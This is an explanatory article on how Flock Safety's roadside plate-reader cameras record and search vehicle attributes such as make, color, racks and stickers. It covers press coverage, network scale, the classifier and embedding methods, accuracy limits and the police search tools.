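# How Flock Safety's cameras identify cars without a license plate

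## The June 2026 reports and how plate readers work

Flock Safety is an Atlanta company, in business since 2017, whose roadside cameras record traffic for police departments, homeowners' associations and businesses across the United States. The cameras are automated license plate readers (ALPRs), which photograph passing vehicles, use software to turn each plate into text, and store the text with the time and place. Each stored record of one vehicle passing one camera is called a read. Police use reads to get an alert when a wanted car drives by and to find out afterwards which cars were near a crime. Flock Safety calls these uses "proactive" and "investigative" in a fact sheet.

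Flock's software also stores what the car looks like. Each visible trait, such as the make, the color, a roof rack or a missing plate, is called an attribute, and a vehicle's attributes together form its vehicle signature. An officer with only part of a plate number, or none, can search the stored reads by appearance. Many drivers first heard of this in June 2026, when three consumer websites wrote about it.

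The earliest report was SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number*, dated June 14. It described a feature called Vehicle Fingerprint that tracks make, body style, roof racks, bumper stickers and decals. SlashGear concluded that the plate "almost becomes optional", because police can start with a partial view of a car and fill in the rest. The car site Jalopnik published the boldest version on the afternoon of June 15. Carter (2026), *Flock's 80,000 AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras Can Find Your Car*, covered the same feature, and its headline continues "Even If You Don't Have A License Plate". A few hours later, the technology site BGR published a survey of Flock's whole product line, Hively (2026), *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates*. It listed more identifying traits than SlashGear had, including damage and aftermarket wheels as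 well as make, body type and color, and applied them to buses, trucks and bicycles as well as cars.

The three articles appeared within two days on sites owned by one publisher, Static Media. None describes a test of the feature, and they mostly repeat what Flock tells its customers, so they are weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

### Where the claim came from

Carter credits the Raleigh News & Observer, a North Carolina newspaper, which had reviewed a presentation that Flock made to the State Bureau of Investigation, the state's detective agency. On July 3, the security technologist Bruce Schneier covered the story in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* (Schneier, 2026). He dates the presentation to 2024 and quotes a news report about it, very probably the newspaper's. According to that report, Flock told officers that they could learn more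 about a car "even when you don't have full plate information", from its decals, bumper stickers, racks, and temporary or unusual state tags. Flock also promised "stronger cases with less information upfront", and advertised a search for vehicles that move together and another that covers several places at once. SlashGear names no source but mentions the same two searches, so its account may come from the same slides or from Flock's website, where the company advertises much the same things.

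The presentation was probably given during a round of sales meetings. The North Carolina State Bureau of Investigation told legislators in its *Initial Report on the Pilot Program to Install Automatic License Plate Readers* (2026) that it and the state transport department met several vendors in August 2024 to learn what kinds of reader were on the market and what software came with them. The Bureau does not name the vendors or describe their slides, so the connection is an inference based on the matching year and audience.

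Flock's phrase and Jalopnik's headline sound alike, but "you" refers to different people in them. In Flock's phrase, "you" is a police officer who lacks the full plate number because the witness caught only three characters or none. The car may still have a plate, and the camera may have read it. In Jalopnik's headline, "you" is a driver whose car no longer has a plate. The slide, as quoted in the press, supports only a claim about officers with incomplete information.

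Flock's older marketing provides evidence for the headline. In 2022 or before, it already listed "covered plates" and "missing plates" among the things the software records, so a car with no plate still produces a read, and the missing plate is another attribute to search by. "Find your car" is harder to defend. The Texas Tribune (2026), which describes the fingerprint as independent of the license plate, gives the example of a search for a blue Toyota Corolla with bumper stickers. Such a search returns every matching car that passed the chosen cameras, and the officer has to decide which one is right.

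### The North Carolina pilot

The Bureau was meeting vendors because a 2023 state law, amended in 2024, let the transport department sign agreements with it to put plate readers along state-maintained roads. The Bureau let each local agency choose its vendor. Raleigh's police installed the first cameras on July 20, 2025. By mid-March 2026, 17 of the 32 participating agencies had cameras running, at 140 locations.

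*Report Calls for More License Plate Scanners in North Carolina*, a News & Observer story on the pilot that also ran in Government Technology, lists Leonardo, Motorola and Verkada as vendors alongside Flock. It counts at least nine agencies that use Flock cameras or have access to its database. According to Axios' *North Carolina SBI pushes to expand license plate camera network* (2026), the transport department also has a separate agreement with Flock for cameras on state roads, which a spokesperson said provide only live updates on road conditions.

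The Bureau asked to extend the pilot for two more years, with $225,000 a year to buy access to the vendors' databases and grants to local agencies, with the goal of covering every entrance to and exit from the state. The 2026 state budget instead replaced the pilot with permanent authority, as Doran notes in *Cameras are watching everyone. Who's watching the cameras?*, an opinion piece critical of the program.

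The pilot's figures are useful because they come from the agencies' own counts, while most figures about Flock come from the company. The 17 agencies' totals add up to about 152.7 million captured plates by March 15, 2026. North Carolina has about 6.7 million registered passenger vehicles, so that is an average of roughly 23 reads per vehicle. The average is only a rough guide because the agencies gave the Bureau no breakdown between local and out-of-state plates. The reads are also spread unevenly because the 140 locations are on particular roads, so some commuters must account for hundreds of reads while plenty of cars in other counties have none.

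Only a small part of Raleigh's data concerns wanted cars. The city's three camera locations had captured 14.8 million plates by mid-March. Up to the end of January, they had set off 956 alerts from the national crime database, 227 of them for stolen vehicles. If traffic was steady over the period, that is about one alert for every 12,000 or 13,000 reads. The system also stores the other reads, which are of cars that nobody had listed, and officers search them when they have only a description.

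The Bureau hardly mentions vehicles' appearance. It tells legislators that the data may include plate number, time, location and, "sometimes, a vehicle description". Two of its success stories involve orange vehicles, a Dodge Charger and a Jeep, each linked to a killing. It does not explain how investigators found either one, but a bright orange vehicle is easy to search for by color.

### An older feature with two names

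Very little of what the three sites described was new in June 2026. *Fast-Growing Company Flock is Building a New AI-Driven Mass-Surveillance System* (Stanley, 2022), a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), had quoted Flock on its searchable "Vehicle Fingerprint" more than four years earlier. Flock then listed make, type, color, plate, the plate's state, covered and missing plates, and "unique features like roof racks and bumper stickers". That list covers nearly everything in SlashGear's account. Stanley also pointed out that police could use bumper stickers to search for people by political opinion, which the 2026 articles mostly passed over. The paper drew in part on earlier reporting by Vice about Flock's network for sharing camera data among police departments, then called TALON.

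Other companies' plate readers can also identify cars by their appearance. NACDL, the American association of criminal defense lawyers, notes that police can search most plate reader systems by make, model and color without knowing the plate. Bloomberg Law's *Bootleggers, Cops, and Cars* (2025) discusses Flock and its rival Motorola Solutions together and describes cameras that capture make and model and read bumper stickers. These accounts are hard to reconcile with Flock's claim, recorded in the encyclopedia article *Flock Safety*, that its fingerprint technology is unique among plate readers. Flock may well record finer detail than its competitors, such as dents or a door in the wrong color, but the general method was common before Jalopnik reported on it. Schneier makes a similar point about Flock's search for cars that travel together, noting that the US National Security Agency ran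 this kind of search on cell phone locations years ago.

The same thing has two trade names. "Vehicle Fingerprint" is the older one and appears in both the 2022 marketing and the 2024 presentation. "Vehicle signature" later came into use alongside it, and Hively uses both within a few lines. In April 2026 Flock Safety (2026) was also advertising "vehicle intelligence" that goes beyond license plates, a looser term that also covers movement patterns. "Fingerprint" is the most likely of these terms to mislead, because a human fingerprint belongs to one person, while thousands of cars may share a make, a color and a roof rack.

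By 2026, far more cameras were supplying the feature with reads. The usefulness of a search by appearance depends on the collection of reads it covers, and that collection had grown enormously.

### How large the network is

According to Flock, its fixed cameras were in 1,400 cities in early 2022 and photographed more than a billion vehicles a month. The encyclopedia article puts Flock in over 4,000 cities and 42 states by 2024. In June 2026, Carter reported 80,000 cameras in 49 states, and SlashGear's *Flock Camera Controversy* said they scanned tens of billions of plates a month.

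Oakland's numbers allow a rough check of the "tens of billions" figure. SlashGear's June 14 article reports that the city's 293 plate readers made more than 638 million reads in 2025, or about 180,000 per camera per month. If all 80,000 cameras were as busy as Oakland's, they would make 14 to 15 billion reads a month. Raleigh's three locations ran at more than three times Oakland's rate, though they are on heavily used state roads. So "tens of billions" is on the high side for a network like Oakland's, but quite possible for one with many highway cameras.

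Other reports give higher camera counts. The Next Web's *Flock's surveillance cameras are spreading fast across the US* (2026) opens with more than 100,000 Flock cameras, then cites Engadget as saying that Flock makes the vast majority of the 100,000-plus readers on American roads. These claims differ, and if Engadget is right, Flock's own share is somewhat under 100,000. By August, AInauten's news digest *Flock cameras are everywhere* was repeating a figure of 120,000. That figure is secondhand and deserves less weight, although Flock may have installed more cameras over the summer.

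The best check on all this is a log, released by police in Danville, Illinois, of outside agencies' searches that included their cameras between June 2024 and May 2025. INDY Week found that one of those searches, by the Raleigh police, covered more than 6,200 Flock networks and 76,000 devices. Although "devices" may include equipment other than plate readers, the log puts the network at around 80,000 without relying on a press release. It also shows that one officer in North Carolina could search nearly all of it at once.

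Counts of communities differ far more than counts of cameras. Hively gave more than 12,000 communities in June, while Fortune (2026) gave more than 5,000 in late August. The most likely explanation is that "community" has no fixed meaning. Flock sells to towns and police departments, but also to schools, shops, prisons, parks, churches and residential developments. Counting places with at least one Flock camera gives a much lower number than counting customers, since a single suburb may contain a police department, a shopping center and several homeowners' associations that each pay for their own cameras. The 6,200 networks in the Danville log are another unit. For finding a car, the number of cameras and the share of them that an officer can search matter more than any of these counts.

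### From photograph to owner

Reading a plate takes a chain of steps, and attribute search borrows most of them.

The camera watches the road continuously, and when its software detects a vehicle, it takes a burst of still pictures, roughly six to 12 per vehicle according to a ZDNET article excerpted by beSpacific. It takes several because headlights, shadow or a passing truck may spoil any single frame. Flock's standard model, the Falcon, can photograph cars traveling more than 60 miles an hour across two lanes, and a long-range version handles three lanes and speeds above 100.

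Next the software finds the plate in the picture by looking for a small rectangle with characters on it. It crops the picture to that rectangle and corrects for the angle. It then turns the shapes into letters and digits, as a scanner does with a printed page. It also has to identify the issuing state, because two states can issue the same combination of characters to different cars.

A plate reader is powerful mainly because it turns the plate into a short string of text, which a computer can check for a match against millions of others almost instantly. A car's appearance is harder to compare. Two people may disagree about whether a car is gray or silver, and two cameras may record its color differently at different times of day. But the text depends on the plate being legible. When mud, a tow hitch or a tinted cover hides the plate, a system that stored only text would have nothing useful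 to keep. Flock's system still has the photographs and whatever attributes the software can draw from them.

The system then stamps the record with the date, the time and the camera's coordinates. Flock's cameras send images and data over the cellular network to the company's cloud servers, so someone at one desk can search records from cameras in thousands of towns.

The system compares each plate it reads with a hot list, a list of wanted vehicles. The main one in the United States comes from the FBI's National Crime Information Center. In North Carolina, the check covers stolen vehicles and plates, cars used in crimes, wanted and missing people, sex offenders and protection orders, and a match reaches officers within seconds, according to the North Carolina State Bureau of Investigation. Other lists include less serious entries, such as unpaid parking tickets and inclusion in a gang database,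 according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. Flock's customers can also make their own lists. Stanley reported in 2022 that Flock's cameras updated their copy of the national list only twice a day, so a car that police had already returned to its owner could keep setting off alerts for up to 12 hours.

Reads that match nothing are stored for periods that vary widely. North Carolina law allows 90 days, the City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?* gives 30 days for the city's data, and some agencies elsewhere keep theirs indefinitely. Flock's standard period was 30 days until August 13, 2026, when the company announced a cut to seven, with an exception for data related to a criminal investigation, News From The States reported. To explain the cut, Flock said that about 90 percent of searches were already made within a week of the data's collection. The ACLU responded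 that the details of the change, which include a new "Evidence Mode" for cases that need more time, may cause problems.

The shorter period reduces how many reads police can search by appearance, but not to the network's earlier size. If "tens of billions" of monthly reads means 20 billion, seven days' worth is between four and five billion, while a full month in 2022 had only a little over one billion.

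Police have traditionally needed a plate number to search the stored reads. Around 2021, Flock began one of its pitches to police with "If you know the specific license plate in question" and offered a report of that car's history. The officer types in the plate and sees which cameras recorded it and when, usually on a map. Agencies that opt in to Flock's national lookup can run this search without a warrant on the reads of every other agency that has opted in.

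In The Paper's *What Burke County's Flock cameras can -- and can't -- do*, a North Carolina official explains that Flock holds no motor vehicle registry data and does not itself connect a car with its owner. An officer has to look up the plate number in the state's registration records, which list the person who registered the car, who may not have been driving it.

A search that starts without a plate normally ends at the same registry. An officer who searches for a blue Corolla with a roof rack gets photographs of matching cars, and in most of them the camera has also read the plate. The officer picks the car he thinks is right and uses its plate number to look up the owner. If the car has no plate, as in Jalopnik's headline, the search can still return pictures, places and times, but there is no number to look up in the registry. Police would have to find a read from a day when the plate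 was on, or stop the car.

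## The vehicle signature: how a photograph becomes a searchable description

An officer who searches without a plate number has to rely on the vehicle signature, the set of attributes in each read. The software derives the signature from the photographs taken at each camera, so it describes how a car looked at one place and time. If the owner removes a roof rack on Tuesday, the signatures in Wednesday's reads will differ from those in Monday's.

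### What Flock says it stores

*Vehicle Recognition Software for Investigation-grade LPR* (Lieberman, 2026), an article on Flock's blog, gives the company's fullest recent list, with ten attributes: make, color, body type, racks on top, racks at the back, toolboxes, decals, bumper stickers, temporary plates and the absence of a plate.

Every vehicle has a make, a body type and a color, but decals, stickers, racks and toolboxes are added by owners, so they narrow a search much more when a car has them. Toolboxes are mostly found on pickups, so the software can usually record more about a contractor's truck than about a plain sedan.

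Older Flock Safety documents give slightly different lists. An undated brochure leaves out toolboxes and adds "State Registration", presumably the state that issued the plate. A datasheet for the Falcon camera adds covered plates and "accessories", which could mean almost anything attached to a car.

These lists don't specify whether the software records a bumper sticker's wording or only its presence. This matters for Stanley's worry that police could search for people by political opinion, because a filter for "has a bumper sticker" returns cars with stickers for any party, as well as cars with nonpolitical ones. An officer can still read the stickers in the resulting photographs.

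Three other traits appear in some accounts but not in Lieberman's list:

- **Model.** Flock contradicts itself here. Flock Safety's *Why Vehicle Intelligence Matters* (2026) includes the model among the details its system collects, and Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* tells readers that officers can search by "make/model". The brochure and Lieberman mention only the make. The software may estimate a model for some vehicles without offering it as a filter to every customer.
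- **Damage.** Flock Safety's *Vehicle Fingerprint Technology* lists "alterations" and "damage" among the things a customer can search by. Flock also describes a kidnapping in which its system surfaced a vehicle's color and visible damage, and investigators found the child within hours. That case combined plate reader data with video from an apartment building, and Flock does not explain whether software classified the damage or a person noticed it.
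- **Aftermarket wheels.** This one comes from journalists, namely Hively and the ZDNET article that beSpacific excerpted. Flock's "alterations" might include wheels, but its own lists do not name them.

The evidence that police can search for scratches is weaker. Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast* suggests that police could look for a pickup with paint scratches on its left side and a dirt bike in the bed. The example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show that anyone has run such a search on a plate reader.

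WIRED's reporters reconstructed part of Flock's search screen from the code that officers' browsers receive and found tools for searching by vehicle type, color and features, according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*. This is the best outside evidence for the core of Flock's advertised list, but it doesn't show how well each filter works.

### From several photographs to one description

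Once the pictures reach Flock's servers, software there reads the plate and analyzes the vehicle's attributes, according to the Falcon datasheet.

That software first has to find the car in each picture. Programs that do this are called object detectors. According to *Object Detection Software*, a page from ROC, another company that sells them, they return the class of the object (a vehicle, a person), a box marking its position in the image, and a confidence score. The score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that expresses how strongly the software favors its answer. A score of 0.9 means "right nine times in ten" only if the maker has compared the scores with actual results and corrected them.

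Next, the software crops the picture to the box and passes it to a set of classifiers, each of which chooses from a fixed list of answers. For color, a classifier might return 0.81 for blue, 0.12 for gray, 0.05 for black and 0.02 for everything else, and the system would record "blue". A roof rack needs only one number because the answer is yes or no. To identify the make, software can use the badge and the shape of the bodywork. Sighthound's *Vehicle Classification Models Explained with MMCG and Beyond*, which describes a competing product, mentions logos, grille shapes and paint color.

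Classifiers that recognize features such as roof racks are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic containing millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers collect photographs labeled with the right answers instead of writing rules for what a roof rack looks like. A training program adjusts the numbers little by little until the network's answers mostly match the labels. The network can then label new photographs.

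#### Who supplies the right answers

Some of the labels used to train Flock's AI come from freelancers in the Philippines. In late 2025, 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* reported on training materials and an online panel that the company had accidentally exposed. The leak showed that Flock hired workers through the freelance site Upwork to review and classify footage, including images of people and vehicles in the United States. The workers sorted vehicles by color, make and model and typed out their license plates, according to Wilkins, who covered the leak for Futurism.

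The freelancers label a sample of the reads, and the software applies their judgments to the rest. Lieberman puts the network at more than 20 billion reads a month. At ten seconds each, labeling them all by hand would take roughly 350,000 people working full time, so Wilkins's conclusion that Flock hardly needs AI can't be right.

The workers' judgments do matter, though, because if they tend to call dark silver cars gray, the software will learn to do the same in every town. A classifier also can't identify a trait that nobody put on its list. This is probably why Flock's attributes are ordinary things like racks and toolboxes, which are common enough to supply plenty of examples and easy for a stranger to recognize.

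Officers may supply some corrections too. TechRadar reports that they can rate search results for relevance and accuracy, and that Flock uses the ratings to refine the results page. It doesn't report whether Flock also uses them to train the classifiers.

#### Combining the pictures and storing the result

With six to 12 pictures per vehicle, the classifiers may disagree with themselves. Glare might make a blue car look white in two frames out of eight. A simple remedy is to average the scores, so that six good frames outvote two bad ones. Flock has not described its exact method for plate readers, but the idea of using several images to raise confidence appears in a patent, Flock Group's *System and method for object based query of video content captured by* (2020). (Flock Group is the company's corporate name.)

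The result is a short list of labels, which a computer can search almost as quickly as plate text. The invented record below describes a car whose plate the camera could only partly read.

| Field | Stored value | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | No. 118, Main Street, northbound | |
| Time | March 3, 2026, 4:52 p.m. | |
| Photographs | 8 | |
| Plate text | KLM 4?7, one character hidden | 0.58 |
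| Plate state | North Carolina | 0.93 |
| Make | Toyota | 0.94 |
| Body type | Sedan | 0.98 |
| Color | Blue | 0.81 |
| Top rack | Yes | 0.88 |
| Back rack | No | 0.97 |
| Toolbox | No | 0.99 |
| Decal | No | 0.71 |
| Bumper sticker | Yes | 0.90 |
| Temporary plate | No | 0.96 |
| No plate | No | 0.99 |

Flock's published lists include every attribute in the table. The confidence column is based on the patent, and the real system may store its scores in another form or discard them after choosing a label.

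An officer who searches for a blue Toyota sedan with a roof rack will find this record, but one whose witness remembered a gray car will miss it unless the search also covers the software's second-choice labels. Each added filter shortens the list of results but may also exclude the right car. If each of four labels were correct 90 percent of the time and the errors were independent, the right car would pass all four filters only about 66 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The real rates could be much better or worse. Lieberman publishes accuracy figures for capturing vehicles and reading plates, but none for make, color or racks.

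A signature lasts as long as the read it belongs to, so Flock's August 2026 cut in its standard retention period applies to signatures too.

### What the patent describes

Flock calls its Vehicle Signature "patented" but does not name the patent in its marketing. US10795933B1, issued on October 6, 2020, fits the description. Its inventors are Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, and Matt Feury.

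A neighborhood watch may have several video cameras that record around the clock, and most of the footage contains nothing of interest. Someone looking for a particular car has to guess the time and place and then watch. In the patent, Langley and Feury propose to solve this problem by having software go through the video beforehand and build a database of the objects in it. For each object, the database holds an object class, "aspects" of the object, confidence scores, and the time and location. For a car, the class would be "vehicle", and the aspects would be traits such as color. A user could then search for the object directly. The system could also raise an alarm when an object with a certain class and aspects appears.

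The software would also calculate "fingerprint data" for each object and compare it with data from other frames and video streams, which improves the statistics and raises the confidence scores. The likely reasoning is that matching a car across frames lets the software combine the information from each. If one camera had only a side view of a car, another camera's clear view of the badge could identify the make.

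A patent is a poor guide to what a company sells, because its owner has the right to stop others from using what its claims define but never has to build any of it. This patent concerns video from any number of unrelated sources, while Flock's plate readers take still pictures with the company's own cameras. Some of the patent's ideas clearly reached the product. Customers can search by attribute, and the Falcon datasheet lists notifications for "Vehicle Fingerprint matches". Other ideas, such as the confidence scores, are harder to find. TechRadar reports that Flock's software shows officers a warning that AI can make mistakes but gives them no real way to judge how inaccurate a result might be, which suggests that they don't get a useful version of the scores.

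Flock's product can differ widely from its patents, as it does on race. 404 Media notes that a Flock patent mentions cameras detecting "race". According to TechRadar, WIRED reconstructed the deployed software and found that it blocks search terms related to race, ethnicity and religion.

### Two meanings of "fingerprint"

Like a witness's description, the list of attributes that the Falcon datasheet calls a "unique Vehicle Fingerprint" is less distinctive the more common the car is.

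Software can also compare cars by their overall look, without describing it in words. A neural network turns each picture into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, so that pictures of similar things get similar numbers. The individual numbers usually have no simple meaning, such as "blue" or "roof rack", so the lists are useful only when compared with each other.

In a simplified example, the software reduces each picture to three numbers. The first picture gives (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), the second (0.8, 0.2, 0.4) and the third (0.1, 0.9, 0.3). A common measure called cosine similarity treats each list as an arrow and measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same. The first two pictures score 0.99, and the first and third score 0.32. The software would rate the first two as probably showing the same car.

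Engineers train such a network on groups of three pictures: two of the same car from different cameras, and one of another car. In one standard method, the penalty for each group is

max(0, *d*(same car) − *d*(other car) + *m*)

where *d* is the distance between two embeddings and *m* is a safety margin. The penalty drops to zero once the other car is farther away than the same car by at least the margin. After many such groups, the network has learned to give weight to whatever separates one car from another, perhaps a dent or the position of a sticker, and to ignore what changes between cameras, such as the light.

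Vehicle re-identification is the research field that works on this task. According to Ultralytics, which makes image recognition software, the usual sequence is to detect the vehicles, turn each one's color, shape and texture into an embedding, then compare embeddings across times and cameras. If this works well, the embedding is much closer to what people mean by a fingerprint than a list of attributes is.

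### How well software recognizes a car again

Researchers measure this with shared collections of pictures. One of the most widely used is VeRi-776, which a group in Beijing released in 2016. It has about 50,000 images of 776 vehicles, taken in one day by 20 street cameras within about a square kilometer. The researchers identified which pictures showed the same vehicle, then split the vehicles into 576 for training and 200 for testing so a system can't score well by memorizing the test cars. CityFlow, from 2019, uses 40 cameras at ten intersections in a mid-sized American city.

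In a test, the system gets one picture of a car, called the query, and ranks a gallery of other pictures by their similarity to it. Pictures of the query car from the same camera don't count, because matching them would be too easy. Researchers report two numbers from the test.

Rank-1 accuracy is the share of queries for which the top result shows the right car. Mean average precision also depends on how high the car's other pictures rank. Suppose the gallery has three pictures of the car and the system ranks them 1st, 3rd and 6th. The share of correct results up to each of those places is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, which averages about 0.72. Mean average precision is the mean of these averages over all queries. Rank-1 accuracy counts this query as a full success, even though half of the first six results show the wrong car.

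By the early 2020s, the best systems had a rank-1 accuracy above 95 percent on VeRi-776 and a mean average precision a little over 80 percent. Current systems probably do better. The gap between the two scores matters to police because rank-1 accuracy roughly measures how well a system can find a car once, while following a car across a city depends on finding all of its pictures, which is closer to what mean average precision measures.

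Even a near-perfect score on this test would be weak evidence of how well a search of Flock's network works, because the test has only 200 cars. If every other car had a 1 in 10,000 chance of looking more like the query than the right car does, the right car would almost always rank first among 200 cars, but about ten lookalikes would rank above it among 100,000. The test gallery also always includes the right car. In a real investigation, that car may never have passed a camera, and the system would still return the cars that look most like it.

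In *Towards Accurate Visual and Natural Language Based Vehicle Retrieval Systems*, Khorramshahi (2021) explains that embeddings of a vehicle's overall appearance often fail to separate two cars of the same make, model, color and year. Such cars are built to be identical and differ only in small details acquired later, such as a sticker or a scratch, which may cover only a few dozen pixels in a picture of a passing car. Khorramshahi therefore argues that a system must also examine particular regions of the vehicle closely.

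Viewing angle makes this worse because photos of a car's front and rear show almost none of the same surface. A dent in the tailgate doesn't help identify the car in a photo of its hood. Khorramshahi also notes that embeddings of overall appearance work poorly when an object blocks part of the car.

At night, the software loses much of the information it uses by day. Many plate readers light the road with infrared, which makes plates stand out but produces pictures without true color. Flock's brochure advertises its NightVision feature as a way to identify fingerprint characteristics after dark, whether or not the plate is visible. Lieberman is more cautious and advises buyers to test any vendor's system at night and in low light. The capture figures in Lieberman's article cover clear weather, rain, dawn and dusk.

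### Whether Flock uses embeddings

Flock has offered something like a search by a vehicle's overall look since 2021. That year, Government Technology's *Flock Safety Gives Users Expanded Vehicle Location Abilities* reported on a package that let police upload a still picture of a vehicle from any source, such as a doorbell camera or a phone, and check whether Flock's cameras had recorded it. The package cost between $2,500 and $5,000 a year. Langley described a Texas agency that uploaded a side view from closed-circuit footage. The search left only "the one car that had to be it", Langley said, and police arrested someone minutes later.

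Such a feature could compute an embedding of the uploaded picture and look for images with similar embeddings, or it could run the software's classifiers on the picture and search for the same make, color and racks. Langley's story is consistent with both. It is also a salesman's anecdote about a success, so it doesn't show how often the search failed.

Flock's job advertisements from 2025 are more specific about the technology:

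- Flock Safety's *Staff Machine Learning Scientist* sought someone to lead work on "our core embedding-based retrieval systems". The advertisement names CLIP and SigLIP, two families of models that give pictures and sentences comparable embeddings, so that the words "red truck" land near pictures of red trucks. The new hire would begin by learning the design of FreeForm, Flock's plain-language search.
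- Flock Safety's *Senior Machine Learning Engineer* asked for experience with embedding-based re-identification, for work on detecting plates and vehicles.
- Flock Safety's *Staff Machine Learning Engineer, Multi-Target Multi-Camera* was for a role in tracking "people, vehicles, or other objects across multiple cameras", which would take Flock "beyond single-camera capabilities".

The first advertisement is good evidence that Flock already used embeddings by 2025, because the company was hiring someone to improve an existing system. But that system was for FreeForm, which TechRadar says needs a full video camera and doesn't work on a plate reader. The multi-camera advertisement indicates that Flock was still developing automatic tracking from camera to camera in March 2025. Advertisements also describe what a company wants to build, and some of those projects never ship.

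So Flock almost certainly has the second kind of fingerprint for video. It is unclear whether its 80,000 or more plate readers also produce one, and most of what Flock publishes about them concerns lists of attributes. The two products also overlap. Flock Safety's *Video Cameras* lists Vehicle Signature search as a feature of the video models, so a customer with both kinds of camera can search for attributes on either.

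### What other companies offer

The general method behind Flock's fingerprint technology is not unique to Flock, contrary to the company's claim. Motorola Solutions, whose readers Bloomberg Law described, also uses it, and Sighthound sells software that reads the plate and then recognizes the make, model and color from the same image.

The idea is also older than Flock's patent. In March 2016, the year before Flock was founded, a Boston company named Netra filed the patent application *Object detection and classification* (Kant, 2016). It covers software that sorts an object into broad and narrow categories, attaches a probability to each descriptor, and uses the descriptors to match one object with another. Flock's patent may still be valid, since a patent needs only some specific new element, but it doesn't show that Flock was the first to search for objects using machine-generated descriptions.

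Flock's sales material mostly avoids this comparison. Flock's *Not All LPRs Are Created Equal* contrasts attribute matching with readers that return only plate text, which favors Flock and leaves out competitors whose readers do more. Lieberman's advice to buyers is fairer. She tells them to check how many traits each vendor's software can search, which suggests that more than one vendor offers the feature.

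Flock may still recognize more traits than its rivals, or recognize them more reliably. Researchers could check this by testing several vendors' software on the same photographs. Flock also has an unusually large network to search, but the ACLU pointed out in 2022 that Motorola and Vigilant Solutions, a company Motorola had bought, also ran a giant nationwide plate database. Motorola also owns Avigilon, whose video software can tell cars from people and read plates, according to the EFF, a digital rights group that examined the user manual.

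Less is public about Axon, the body camera company that has become an alternative for cities leaving Flock. It was building plate readers into police dashboard cameras by 2021. Engadget reported that Denver canceled its Flock contract after protests and gave the work to Axon, but did not say whether Axon's readers also record racks and stickers. Diaz (2026) reports in *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* that dozens of cities have dropped Flock and some have gone to its competitors. Privacy experts told Diaz that those companies are no better. A city that leaves Flock because of the vehicle signature should therefore ask the next vendor for its list of searchable attributes before signing.

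## Searching without a plate: filters, plain-language queries, alerts and movement patterns

Police who lack a full plate number can search Flock's reads in four main ways. They can pick attributes from a menu, describe the car in ordinary words, ask for an alert the next time such a car drives by, or look for a pattern of movement. The table has five rows because Flock sells two kinds of movement search.

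| Search | What the officer enters | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute filters | Traits such as "blue" and "sedan", any known plate characters, cameras, a time range | Photographs of cars that fit |
| FreeForm | A phrase such as "white F-150 with a ladder in the back" | Photographs that fit the phrase |
| Described-vehicle alert | A description, saved in advance | A notice when a matching car passes a camera |
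| Convoy search | The plate of one known car | Other cars that often pass the same cameras at about the same time |
| Multi-geo search | Several places and times | Cars that cameras recorded at more than one of them |

Visual Search, a tool from 2021, works much like FreeForm, except that police upload a picture of a car instead of entering a phrase.

### Attribute filters

Police in Orange, California, teach the filters from the city's short *Flock Training Outline*, which describes their quirks more openly than Flock's marketing does. An officer opens the search tab and works down a column of filters for image, plate and color. The officer must also enter a reason, such as a report or call number. A police dispatch manual titled *Flock Safety*, revised in January 2024, requires a reason, a case number and an offense type for every search.

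By default, the software leaves out results with a confidence score below 75 percent. The product therefore uses the confidence scores described in Flock's patent, at least as a threshold that officers can lower. The threshold may apply to each trait separately. If it does, a car that the software rates 81 percent likely to be blue will show up in a search for blue cars, but the same car photographed in glare and rated 70 percent will not. Lowering the threshold can bring back the second photo, but it also lets in more wrong results. An officer who doesn't know about the threshold may conclude that the car never passed the camera.

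The menu also lacks some colors, including orange. Officers in Orange learn to search for orange vehicles by choosing red and overriding the confidence threshold, so they have to sift through some red cars to find even a bright orange one.

If a witness remembers all of a plate except the third character, the officer types a question mark in its place. If the witness remembers only two characters, the officer has to tick a box for partial plates, or the software will look for a plate two characters long.

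Even an incomplete plate narrows a search far more than most descriptions do. An officer searching only for a "blue sedan" may have hundreds of photographs to look through. If only one character of the plate is missing, there are at most 36 possible plates in a given state (26 letters and ten digits), and few of those will be on blue sedans that passed the right camera that evening. This helps explain why Thomas Oates, the police chief of Woonsocket, Rhode Island, whom Lieberman quotes, says that police have "a good chance of identifying the vehicle" from a good description, even with only part of the plate.

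### FreeForm

Flock announced FreeForm in February 2025 for descriptions that the filter menu doesn't cover, such as a pickup with a ladder in its bed. Flock Safety's *The Future of Investigations* (2025) gives "white F-150 with a ladder in the back" and "blue SUV with a racing stripe" as sample searches.

Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* quotes an operator at the Elk Grove police department who sometimes had to look through 6,000 hits for the right car, where a search can now return three. This customer testimonial leaves out how often the right car is among the three. Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025) covered Flock Intelligence, a broader plain-language product that returns a few dozen relevant images in a few seconds.

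#### How words can find pictures

Software of this type usually has two neural networks, one for pictures and one for text, which produce embeddings of the same length. Engineers train them together on captioned pictures. Four captioned pictures, for instance, give 16 possible picture-caption pairs, of which four are correct. Training adjusts both networks so that the embeddings become more similar in the correct pairs and less similar in the other 12. After a very large number of examples, the phrase "ladder in the back" has an embedding similar to those of pictures of trucks carrying ladders, although nobody set up a category for ladders.

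Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LOVO*, describe a complete search system for video built on this idea. Their software computes the picture embeddings once, before anyone has asked a question, and stores them. When a user types a query, the software computes an embedding *q* for the text and looks for the stored embeddings *v* that are most similar to it. With cosine similarity, the measure that also works for comparing two pictures, the score is

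(*q* · *v*) / (|*q*| |*v*|)

where *q* · *v* means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and |*q*| and |*v*| are the lengths of the two arrows. To save time, the software searches only the most promising parts of the database, at the risk of missing a few good matches. A slower network then examines the best candidates together with the words of the query and puts them in a new order.

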